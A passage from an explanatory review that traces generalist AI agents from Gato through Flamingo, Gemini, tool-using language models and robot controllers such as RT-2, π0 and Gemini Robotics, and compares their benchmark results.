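| Simulated bodies | 84.8% | 73.6% | 63.6% |

The comparison with Gato is rough because the two projects used different experts, and Gallouédec and colleagues had to estimate the random scores for Gato's tasks. The last row also compares different sets of simulated bodies. Only the gap on Meta-World looks large enough to take seriously, and it may be due to the lack of prompts to identify the task.

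On Atari, the ordinary mean is more than twice the interquartile mean because high scores in a minority of games pull it up. The network scored 90 in Boxing, where its expert scored 98, but 9 in Breakout, where the expert scored 703. It still beat the average human on 21 of 57 games. Some experts were weak. The Asterix expert averaged about 3,700 points, while a stronger program from 2019 had scored about 999,000. A network that copies the weaker expert is unlikely to discover how the stronger program plays.

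The network was weakest at language. It continued "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book". Its captions usually matched a photograph's general theme but little else.

A small team could therefore reproduce much of Gato's breadth with public data, a sixth of the parameters and far less computation. This supports the claim about breadth, but it also shows that breadth is weak evidence of general ability, since a network can play Boxing and open simulated drawers without being able to complete a simple sentence sensibly. The project tested only one size and no held-out tasks, so it provides almost no evidence about scale or transfer. Gallouédec and colleagues suspected that BabyAI's similar tasks had helped each other, because the network reached 90% there after only 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. In 2024 they wrote that they knew of no work that had demonstrated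 generalisation across domains in such agents.

### Training from scratch

Hoepner and colleagues say that the cost of training policies from scratch was a bottleneck, and that researchers responded by building on models already trained on text and images. Gato was cheap to train, so cost must be a bottleneck mainly for much larger networks. A team starting from scratch that wanted an agent with a large model's language skills would have to pay to repeat that model's training, and also pay for the action data.

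Their own experiment tested a different way to share skills between bodies. They created eight kinds of agent for BabyAI's grid world, each with a different set of moves. Some could move diagonally, for example, while others had to turn first. Gato's method would train one network to predict all their actions. Hoepner and colleagues instead trained a shared planner to predict the next three observations, or what the grid should look like as the agent carries out its instruction. A small separate network for each kind of agent then predicted which of that agent's moves would lead from one observation to the next.

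Training the planner on pooled recordings from six agents improved task completion by up to 42% over training on one agent's recordings alone. It also produced more transfer than copying actions with a separate output layer for each agent. The planner needs information about what each agent can do, because otherwise it may plan a diagonal step for an agent that can't take one. This was a small test in a simple world, but it suggests that agents with different bodies can share predictions of what should happen more easily than they can share actions. Hoepner and colleagues trained their planner from scratch, though they noted that a pretrained text-to-video model could take its place.

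## How did language models come to see images, use tools and act?

Two weeks before it announced Gato, DeepMind published Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images and videos. Flamingo took almost the opposite approach to Gato by keeping an already trained language model and adding vision to it. Oriol Vinyals co-wrote both papers, so DeepMind was exploring the two approaches side by side. Other developers later added tools, and then trial-and-error practice, to models trained mainly on text and other web data. Today's leading systems came from this route of adding abilities to language models.

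### Adding sight to a frozen language model

In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) started with two trained networks. One was Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. The other was an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers and which they had trained to match pictures with their captions. They kept the weights of both networks fixed and trained new layers to connect them.

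An image reaches the language model in three steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features.
2. A small network, the resampler, condenses the grid into 64 lists of numbers, however large the picture or long the video.
3. New layers between the language model's own layers look up the visual information that bears on the text so far, and add it to the language model's calculations.

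In simplified form, each new layer does this:

h′ = h + tanh(α) · V(h, image)

Here h is the language model's internal numbers at a given point in the text, V is what the new layer computes from those numbers and the image, and α is a number that training adjusts. Since α starts at 0 and tanh(0) is 0, an untrained Flamingo produces exactly the text that Chinchilla would. Images affect the text only as training moves α away from 0. When the researchers removed this gate from a 3-billion-parameter version, its overall score fell by 4.2 points and training became unstable.

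Flamingo's training data came from the web and consisted of 43 million pages with their images in place, about 2.1 billion captioned images, and 27 million short videos with descriptions. Reed and colleagues used the same web pages and captioned images for Gato, where they made up about 5% of the training mix. But Gato started from random weights, whereas Flamingo was built on Chinchilla, a language model already trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, some 40 times as much plain text as Gato's data contained.

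Flamingo could also learn a new task from examples in its prompt, as DeepMind had wanted Gato to do. On VQAv2, a test with questions about photographs, it scored 56.3% without example images and 67.6% with 32 examples. The best specialised system scored 80.2%, but only after fine-tuning on 444,000 examples. On six of 16 image and video tests, Flamingo with 32 examples beat the best fine-tuned systems. It could use so many examples partly because its text sequence contains only a short tag for each image, and the new layers look up the image itself separately. In Gato, by contrast, camera patches filled most of the context window.

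Alayrac and colleagues also tested how much the pretrained language model mattered, using the 3-billion-parameter version and a shortened training run. The overall score below averages five test scores, each taken as a percentage of the best published result. In OKVQA, the model must use outside knowledge to answer questions about pictures, and in VATEX it must caption videos.

| Language model inside Flamingo | Overall | OKVQA | VATEX |
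|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and frozen | 70.7 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| Pretrained, then trained further | 62.7 | 33.7 | 53.9 |
| Trained from random weights | 57.8 | 31.5 | 50.1 |

The method in the last row is the closest to Gato's, and it did worst. Its scores fell much more on questions that need outside knowledge than on video captions, which suggests that the language model contributed mainly what it had learned from text. The middle row shows how easily further training can erase that knowledge. Alayrac and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, and found that freezing the language model worked better than adding Chinchilla's original text to the new training data. Starting from a language model was a large advantage for the same amount of further training, though a longer run might have narrowed the gap for the network that started from random weights.

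### One network for text, images, sound and video

A frozen language model keeps its knowledge, but its weights can't adapt to pictures. Google's *Gemini* (2023) avoids this by training one network on text, images, audio and video together. Google calls such a model "natively multimodal". It said Flamingo inspired the way Gemini takes in images, but that Gemini differed because it was multimodal from the beginning of its training and could output images as tokens as well as text.

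Gemini reads text, images and sound as one sequence, in any order, with a video as a series of frames. Sound reaches Gemini as features from a separate Google speech model, so not every part of this "native" system started from raw data.

Gemini is closer to Gato than to Flamingo in that it is also one network that learns from many kinds of data at once. The Gemini report cites the Gato paper, but as work on image understanding. The two models differ mainly in their training data. Google lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video for Gemini, whereas Gato trained mostly on recorded actions.

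Google has kept to this approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) still describes the Gemini 3 series as natively multimodal reasoning models. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a model that creates videos with sound, lists the training data as audio, video, images and text. Categories this broad could include a small amount of recorded button presses or joint movements, but such data clearly wasn't a main part of the training data.

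Gato had been much worse at Atari than a copy trained on Atari alone, which suggested that a model trained on everything might be mediocre at each part. Google raised the same question about Gemini, and found that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, set new records on 10 of 12 text tests, 9 of 9 image tests, 6 of 6 video tests and 5 of 5 speech tests. Breadth evidently didn't stop it from competing with narrower systems. But Google compared Ultra with other models that differed in size and training, which was less informative about the effect of breadth than the Gato paper's comparison with an Atari-only copy. Google didn't report results for a text-only version of Gemini trained with the same computation, so the records don't show whether learning from images made Gemini better or worse at language.

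The context window also grew. Gato's held about a third of a second of its robot's experience. The first Gemini models could take in 32,000 tokens. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes models that take in more than a million, enough for about three hours of video, partly because Google had cut the number of tokens per frame from 258 to 66. A window that long lets an agent keep a long record of what it has tried and what happened.

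### Acting by writing

Flamingo could output only text, so by itself it could describe a photograph but do nothing else with it. A model that writes only text can still act if a program carries out what it writes. Google defines tool use as recognising and executing function calls, for example to search the web, solve a maths problem or run code. A function call is a line of text that names a program and specifies its inputs.

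Language models used tools before Gato. Reed and colleagues cited WebGPT, which OpenAI had trained in 2021 to answer questions using a web browser. In 2023 Google built AlphaCode 2, a programming agent that combined a Gemini model with search and tools. It ranked in the top 15% of entrants in Codeforces programming contests, while its predecessor had reached only the top half. Gemini 2.0, which Google began to release in December 2024, was the company's first model family trained to call tools natively, without a specialised system like AlphaCode 2 around it.

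Suppose that a user uploads a photograph of a restaurant bill from Tokyo and asks what it came to in dollars. The model might handle it like this:

1. The developer has already put a description of the available tools into the model's context. One of them, exchange_rate, needs two currencies and a date.
2. Software adds the photograph and the question to the context as tokens. From these, the model picks out the total, 4,200 yen, and the date, 3 March 2026.
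3. The model writes exchange_rate("JPY", "USD", "2026-03-03"), one token at a time, as it would write a sentence.
4. The surrounding software recognises the call, pauses the model and sends the request to a currency service. If the service returns 0.0065 dollars per yen, the software adds that number to the context as new text.
5. The model continues from the longer context. It can call another tool, such as a calculator, or give the answer, which is $27.30.

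The same loop works for other kinds of action. If a program offers no functions to call, the model can receive a screenshot and write the coordinates of a click. Software then clicks there and returns a new screenshot. For a larger job, the model can write a program, have the computer run it, and use the error messages to correct it.

Gato followed the same basic loop, but each of its actions was much smaller. A 20-second attempt at stacking blocks took 400 commands for the speed of the robot's hand and its gripper, which came to 2,000 action tokens. The currency call takes perhaps 20 tokens, and the service does the rest.

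Gato's action tokens also had no meaning outside the recordings. Token 32,710 stood for a joint angle of half a radian, but in a movement command it stood for about 39% of the hand's top speed along one axis. Gato's training text could not help it learn either meaning. A tool name such as exchange_rate, by contrast, consists of ordinary words in a format common in published code. A developer can therefore add a tool by describing it in the prompt, without the fine-tuning that Gato needed for each new task.

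Gato also had to act faster than models that work through text. To run it on the real robot, Reed and colleagues had to shorten its context to a single step and train it to output all five action tokens in one pass instead of one after another. It still exceeded its limit of 50 milliseconds per command by about 10 milliseconds. A currency service or a code editor can tolerate delays of seconds or minutes, which leaves time for a far larger model. But a model acting through text can do only what the software it is connected to allows, so this approach suits paperwork much better than catching a falling object.

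The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes today's generalist agents as "a shared policy core plus modular tools and memory". Like Gato, they use one network for very different tasks, but they rely on programs outside the network for much of what they can do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is one example. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, it takes in text and images and outputs only text, but it can still use tools and direct several subagents, copies of a model that work on parts of a job at the same time. Some robot systems also work through text, including Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) built on a general Gemini model.

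### Practice after pretraining

Web pages contain plenty of code and explanations, but they rarely record somebody choosing a tool, looking at the result and changing their approach. Developers therefore train models further after pretraining, usually starting with examples of good responses. Google's examples for Gemini 2.5 included tool use. Learning from such examples is behaviour cloning, which is how Gato learned everything.

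Reinforcement learning then lets the model practise. The model attempts a task several times, and a program scores each attempt. For a coding task, the program can run tests on the finished code and give a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. Google calls such rewards verifiable, and also uses rewards that come from a model's judgement. A simple version of the loss for one attempt is

L(θ) = − (R − b) · Σ_l m(l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

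R is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. The mask m is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for the rest, such as a tool's reply. If six of eight attempts fail, b is 0.25. The two successful attempts get a weight of 0.75, which makes their tokens more likely, and the failed ones get −0.25, which makes theirs less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

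Gato's loss is the special case where the tokens come from an expert's recording and the weight is always 1. When the formula includes the reward, the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, and can find solutions that no demonstrator recorded.

The same kind of training taught Gemini models to "think", or write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which Gato did not do. Google reports that a model may run tens of thousands of passes through the network at this stage, and that its accuracy on mathematics, science and coding tests rises when it is allowed to think longer. The model can also search while reasoning, examine what it finds and search again.

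Google used more computation for reinforcement learning in Gemini 2.5 than in Gemini 1.5, and more varied practice tasks, including ones that require several actions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, the score rose from 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, it rose from 30.5% to 74.2%. These gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because Google also changed the architecture and put more code into pretraining.

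*SEAgent* (2025) provides a more direct test, and one that resembles Gato's situation. The researchers wanted one agent to operate several different computer programs. They first tried to train it on all the programs at once by reinforcement learning, and it did worse than agents trained on one program each. They then took three steps:

1. They trained a separate specialist for each program by reinforcement learning.
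2. They trained a single model to copy the specialists' successful attempts.
3. They let that model practise on all the programs by reinforcement learning.

The final model beat both the directly trained generalist and the specialists' combined performance. The first attempt shows that tasks can still interfere with each other, as they did in *IMPALA* and *Distral*. The second step is essentially how Gato was trained, and Gato's training stopped there. *SEAgent* suggests that adding reinforcement learning might have helped, at least for tasks as closely related as operating different programs.

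### Tests on freelance work

Most tests of agents cover a single kind of work, such as programming or web research. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much paid work an agent can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

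An agent receives the brief and the files, and must deliver finished work. Trained human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The agent's score, or automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. This is stricter than Gato's scoring, which gave partial credit.

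In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for testing. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a much stronger model, which it presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table of results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives these scores on the index:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
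| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months and more than doubled from one version of Claude Fable to the next. An agent scoring 41.3% would complete about 95 of the 230 private projects to a professional standard.

A model that only writes text can still produce an animation or a three-dimensional design by writing code that generates the files. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 creating animations, interactive 3D worlds and educational videos with sound this way. It also reports that the model can work for days on a loosely defined engineering problem and coordinate hundreds of subagents. For this kind of work, an agent that only writes can handle a far wider range of tasks than Gato could with its separate codes for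 button presses and joint movements.

The index leaves out much remote work, so 41.3% is not the share of all such work that the model could do. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require talking to the client, jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and jobs that evaluators couldn't easily check in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also excluded physical work, even taking photographs at a particular place.

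## Do robots work better when their controller starts as a language model?

Gato is hard to compare with today's language models on most tasks, because Gato pressed buttons and moved joints while a language model writes text. Robot arms allow a closer comparison. A controller that starts as a language model can output the same kind of action token as Gato and learn from the same kind of recordings, so researchers can change only what the network learned before training on those recordings.

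In July 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a vision-language-action model for controlling robots that started as a language model. The paper *RT-2* contrasts this method with designing a network for vision, language and action from scratch, and cites Gato as an example of a network designed that way.

### Robot commands in a language model's vocabulary

RT-2 started as either PaLI-X, with 5 or 55 billion parameters, or a 12-billion-parameter version of PaLM-E. Both were existing Google models that answer questions about images. RT-2 controlled a robot arm on a mobile base. Each command has three numbers for how far the hand should move, three for how far it should turn, one for how far the gripper should open, and one that ends the attempt. The researchers divided the range of each of the first seven numbers, which are continuous, into 256 equal bins. A command therefore becomes eight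 integers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

Gato gave its bins new token numbers, whereas RT-2 reuses tokens that the pretrained model already has and needs no new layers. PaLI-X has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so bin 124 becomes the token for "124". PaLM-E has no such tokens, so the researchers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent bins.

RT-2 receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, such as picking up a can. It outputs eight action tokens, which software converts into a movement. While the robot is running, the software allows only action tokens, because a word would be useless as a command.

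The robot recordings came from 13 robots that people had guided around an office kitchen over 17 months, with a written instruction for each recording. RT-2 was trained on these together with the web images, captions and questions that the original model had learned from, a method called co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mix for the PaLI-X version and two thirds for the PaLM-E version. Like Gato, RT-2 was trained with ordinary next-token prediction.

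### Unfamiliar objects and instructions

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials. Their main comparison was with RT-1, an earlier Google transformer with 35 million parameters, which learned from the same robot recordings but didn't start as a vision-language model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55B) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
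| New objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New surroundings, easier | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New surroundings, harder | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

Pretraining on millions of web images didn't make RT-2 any better than RT-1 at familiar tasks, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, which RT-1 had already learned from the recordings. It did help when the robot encountered a toy or a desk that wasn't in the recordings.

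The two versions of RT-2 have the same average, although one used ordinary numbers for its commands and the other used rare tokens that were given new meanings. This suggests that RT-2 benefited mainly from what the model had already learned about images and instructions, and that the earlier meanings of the action tokens mattered little. But the PaLM-E version had an advantage because its original training included images from robots, with questions about planning. Some of these images may have resembled the test scenes, although they came without motor commands.

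A second set of trials used instructions that went beyond anything in the robot data. Some asked the robot to put a can on a picture of a heart, move a banana to the sum of two plus one, or move a can to a photograph of a particular celebrity. Others were in Spanish, German or French. RT-1 succeeded in 17% of these trials, the PaLM-E version of RT-2 in 40% and the PaLI-X version in 60%. The gap between RT-1 and the PaLI-X version was widest on symbols, where they scored 16% and 82%. The smaller PaLM-E version did better than the PaLI-X version on arithmetic, 35% to 25%, which the researchers attributed to more mathematics in its pretraining.

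Reed and colleagues had hoped language would provide this kind of transfer. Gato had needed hundreds of demonstrations to stack blue on green instead of red on blue, whereas RT-2 could follow a new instruction without any demonstrations of it. But the new instructions required movements that RT-2 had already learned, such as putting down a can, and the web data helped it determine where to put the can.

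The model in *RT-2* did not learn new movements from the web. The paper lists wiping with a towel, folding and grasping an object by its handle among the model's failures. In a separate test of pushing objects around a table, a related 3-billion-parameter model correctly moved to a pen but then let it roll off the edge. It had practised only on a small set of blocks, which don't roll, and the many web pages that mention pens rolling don't record how hard to push one.

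### Separating pretraining from size

The larger RT-2 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1, so size could explain its lead. The researchers therefore trained PaLI-X's design in several ways and tested it in the six new conditions:

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights, robot data only | 9% | not tried |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on robot data only | 42% | 52% |
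| Pretrained, then trained on robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

The first row is closest to Gato's method, and its result is very poor. With the same design, pretraining raised the average from 9% to 42%. Better robot data can't explain that difference, because the robot data was the same in all three rows.

However, the 9% in the first row is also much worse than RT-1's 32%, and RT-1 had less than a hundredth of the parameters and no vision-language pretraining either. A network with 5 billion weights was evidently far too big to learn from one kitchen's recordings alone. A smaller controller can do much better than 9% without language pretraining. RoboCat had also learned many tasks without it, from a larger and more varied collection of robot data.

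A fairer estimate compares RT-1's 32%, the best result without pretraining, with the results from pretrained networks. The gain is about 12 points at 5 billion parameters and about 31 at 55 billion. This suggests that pretraining helped partly by making a large network usable. Robot recordings alone couldn't train 55 billion weights, but most of the training had already happened on web data, and the recordings only had to adapt the weights. The claim that agents improve with scale, which Gato could barely test, looks stronger for pretrained networks.

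Continuing to train on web data made little difference to the smaller network. The two-point gap could easily be chance, and on the harder new backgrounds the version trained only on robot data did better, 50% to 29%. The larger network gained 11 points. The researchers think the web data stops the model from forgetting what it knew, as freezing the language model did in Flamingo. This would help the larger network more because it has more knowledge to forget.

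The experiments also included three controllers that used pretraining in less demanding ways. Two used pretrained image networks, one of them trained on videos of people doing everyday things, and averaged 10% and 12% in the new conditions. But they were also much worse than RT-1 on familiar tasks, so the way the networks were attached may have been at fault. The third used a vision-language model only to mark the right object in the image before a small controller took over. It scored 35%, clearly improving on RT-1 with new objects but not in new surroundings, where the small controller still had to work in an unfamiliar scene.

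*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) had provided related evidence a few months earlier. It fed camera images and other sensor readings into a pretrained language model and trained the model on web and robot data together. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), this combined training led to better performance than training on single tasks. Unlike Gato, PaLM-E showed positive transfer even from captioned photographs. But its output was text, such as the next step of a plan, and separate controllers turned each step into movement, so the transfer was in deciding what to do.

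### Recordings pooled from many robots

RT-2 learned from one kind of robot in one kind of room. Later in 2023, Google DeepMind and academic laboratories around the world pooled their recordings in a collection called Open X-Embodiment, which had more than a million recorded attempts by 22 kinds of robot. The laboratories had used different cameras, arms and controls, so the researchers converted each command to a common format, with numbers for the hand's movement and rotation and one for the gripper. They didn't try to make the directions match, so the same numbers could send one arm left and another forward, and the network had to infer from the image which robot it was controlling.

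They then trained RT-2 again on part of this collection and called the result RT-2-X. To test whether one robot could learn from another, they had Google's robot attempt tasks that appeared only in recordings of a different, smaller arm. Many of these tasks depended on small differences in the instruction, such as putting an apple *on* a cloth or *near* it. The original RT-2 succeeded in about 27% of these trials and RT-2-X in about 76%. When the researchers left the smaller arm's recordings out of the training data, the success rate fell to about 43%.

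These results support the objection that better robot data can produce gains that might be mistaken for effects of language pretraining. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the rise from 27% to 76% came from the extra robot recordings. But the recordings didn't improve performance on the original tests with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. The added robot data taught RT-2-X skills, but its ability to handle unfamiliar things seems to have come mostly from web data.

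The project also repeated the from-scratch experiment with the pooled data. A pretrained 5-billion-parameter network scored about 44% on the other arm's skills and 52% in the new conditions, while the same network trained from random weights scored 0% and 1%. So even a much more varied collection of robot data wasn't enough to train a network of that size from scratch. As before, the comparison is weakened because the researchers did not look for the network size that would have learned best from robot data alone. It also gives little indication of what would happen with a thousand times as much robot data, which some companies have since tried to collect.

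### From binned commands to smooth movements

Writing commands one token at a time is slow for robots with many joints. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers per command. To plan 50 commands in advance, RT-2's method would need 700 tokens, each requiring a pass through the whole network. The method also rounds each number to one of a fixed set of values, which makes delicate movements coarse.

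Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, presented a different design in October 2024. Its model π0 ("pi-zero") combines a pretrained 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a new network of about 300 million parameters, called the action expert. The larger network processes the images and the instruction. The action expert uses the results to produce 50 commands at once as continuous numbers.

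It does so by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. In training, a program takes the recorded commands A, draws random numbers ε, and mixes the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. The network sees the mixture and the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement by reducing this loss:

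L(θ) = ‖v_θ(A_τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

The term v_θ is the network's prediction. To control the robot, the program starts with fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction in ten small steps. Suppose one number in the noise starts at −0.4 and the right command is 0.8. If the network predicts the direction perfectly, each step adds 0.12, and the tenth step reaches 0.8.

π0 adjusts all 700 numbers at once, so it needs ten passes through the small action expert instead of 700 through the large network. Like Gato's bins, the starting noise lets the network pick one of two good actions instead of averaging them, because different starting points can lead to different movements. With this design, π0 could issue up to 50 commands a second and do jobs such as folding laundry, which had been much too difficult for RT-2.

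Physical Intelligence also trained a smaller version of π0 without a pretrained vision-language model, and it did worse, particularly at following instructions. But it had 470 million parameters and π0 had 3.3 billion, so the gap could again come from size, pretraining or both. π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, far more than RT-2, and its greater dexterity probably comes more from those recordings and the action expert than from web data.

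Adding an action expert can damage the vision-language model. The action expert starts with random weights, so early in training it sends large, fairly arbitrary corrections back into the vision-language model. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Physical Intelligence found that this slowed training and made the robot worse at following instructions. The company blocked these corrections and trained the vision-language model separately to predict actions as tokens, while continuing its training on web data. The action expert could still use what the larger network had learned. This resembles Flamingo's solution, except that the larger network keeps learning about robots.

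### What pretraining adds when robot data is plentiful

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, is a better test of the two explanations. Its task was to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples did not come from mobile robots doing housework. They included recordings of fixed arms and other kinds of robot, and web images with captions and questions.

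The researchers removed one source of training data at a time. Leaving out the recordings from other robots made the housework clearly worse. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the main household tasks, but it made the robot considerably worse at finding kinds of objects that weren't in the robot data. This roughly matched the results of RT-2 and RT-2-X. Robot data, including data from other robots, taught the model how to move, and web data helped it recognise what people were asking for. All the versions still began as a pretrained vision-language model, so the experiment measured only the benefit of continuing to train on web data, which could be smaller than the benefit of starting with it.

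*VLM4VLA* (2026) turned a range of vision-language models into robot controllers, using the same simple method for each, and compared them on three simulated benchmarks. Starting from a pretrained model consistently beat starting from random weights. But models that were better at general vision and language tasks did not reliably make better controllers, nor did extra training in seemingly relevant skills, such as pointing to objects or judging depth, reliably help. The main bottleneck was the part of the model that processes images, rather than the language part.

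That result complicates the case for language pretraining. If a controller simply inherited the language model's understanding, a better language model should make a better robot, on average. Perhaps the simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, needed too little understanding for the difference to matter. Or much of what the controller inherits may be visual, which would make "language pretraining" a slightly misleading name for the training that helps. The usefulness of visual and language training is hard to separate, because vision-language models learn to see largely from captioned pictures.

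Robots can also improve through practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence used a form of reinforcement learning to train a later model, π*0.6, on its own attempts and people's corrections. This more than doubled the amount of work it finished in a given time on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso. The model was already pretrained before this practice, so the gain isn't evidence that pretraining helps.

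The objection about robot data is therefore partly right. Robot data explains much of the progress since RT-2, especially in dexterity, but it doesn't explain RT-2's lead over RT-1, the failure of the large networks trained from scratch, or π0.5's worse performance on unfamiliar objects when it was trained without web data.

### Gemini Robotics and the factory trial

Google DeepMind has continued to build robot models on Gemini. It reported in September 2025 that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could use movements learned on one robot to control another, without a specialised version for each. Carolina Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 as the company's first model to control an entire humanoid, including its legs (*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). A smaller version that runs on the robot itself could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot, even one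 with a very different shape and sensors, usually with fewer than 200 examples.

This is a large improvement on Gato, which controlled one real arm. But success rates depended heavily on the hand. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at using a dustpan. A pair of arms with two-fingered grippers scored between 74% and 90% on picking up objects, sorting tools and precise insertion. The tasks also differed, so the hands don't account for the whole gap, but a hand with 22 separately controlled movements is much harder to learn to control than a gripper that opens and closes.

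DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

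These are relative gains, although *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reported them as the success rates themselves. A 100% gain means that the rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier model's rate must have been 77% or lower on a task type with a 30% gain, and 50% or lower on one with a 100% gain. Without the actual rates, we can't tell how many of the 200 tasks the new model does reliably.

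DeepMind also tried the model on working car production lines with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the trials took place in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, had to take metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time.

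That is a much better rate than Gato's on stacking, in a real factory and with a far more complicated body. But 凤凰网 noted that DeepMind hadn't disclosed the number of trials, how long they took or whether the robot kept up with the production line. How good the rate is also depends on what counts as one success. If the figure is for single brackets, a container that needs ten would be entirely right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If it is for whole containers, the robot is already close to useful.

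The trial is also poor evidence about what pretraining contributed. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had brought a marked improvement, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). So the model needed specific preparation for the job, and DeepMind hasn't published a version of the trial without Gemini's pretraining. According to Gasgoo, DeepMind also used Gemini 4 Argon, its large general model, to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse failures. A language model can improve a robot's data as well as provide its starting weights, which makes the two explanations harder to separate in new systems than they were in RT-2.

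### Two models for one job

At Mercedes-Benz, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning") tracked the whole workflow, while an action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands.

The division works roughly as follows:

1. A person gives an instruction, and the reasoning model looks at the scene and breaks the job into steps.
2. It sends one step to the action model as a command, such as picking up the next bracket.
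3. The action model turns camera images and that command into a stream of movements.
4. The reasoning model watches the result. It then sends the next step, or asks for another attempt if the last one failed.

RT-2 had tried a simple form of this within a single network. After a few hundred extra training steps, one version wrote a short plan before its action tokens. When told that somebody was hungry, it wrote that it would pick up a chocolate bar and then produced the movement. π0.5 also uses one model to choose the next small task and carry it out. So a robot doesn't strictly need two models, even for fairly long jobs.

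Separating the reasoning model from the action model lets the reasoning model be large and slow, and follow a job for several minutes, while the action model stays small enough to react quickly. The reasoning model also doesn't need such precise timing. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that it could find the moment when an event happened in a video with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error hardly matters when deciding whether a bracket is in its container, but it would span about 19 commands for Gato's robot, which needed 20 a second.

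Safety is another reason. In its model card for the on-device version, Google DeepMind recommends pairing the model, which outputs physical actions and no text, with a reasoning model that can judge whether a request is safe. The reasoning model could, for example, check what is in a bottle before the robot hands it over. Developers can also improve the reasoning model's judgement separately, without retraining the robot's movements. 凤凰网 reported that on a new test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

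The drawback is that the two models have to communicate through commands, whereas a person threading a needle adjusts the plan and the fingers together. A short command can't include everything the reasoning model has detected about a slippery part or a bent edge. The action model also receives visual input from the scene, which limits how much information is lost. The accounts of the Mercedes-Benz trial give no result for a single model doing both jobs, so it's unclear whether dividing the work raised the success rate.

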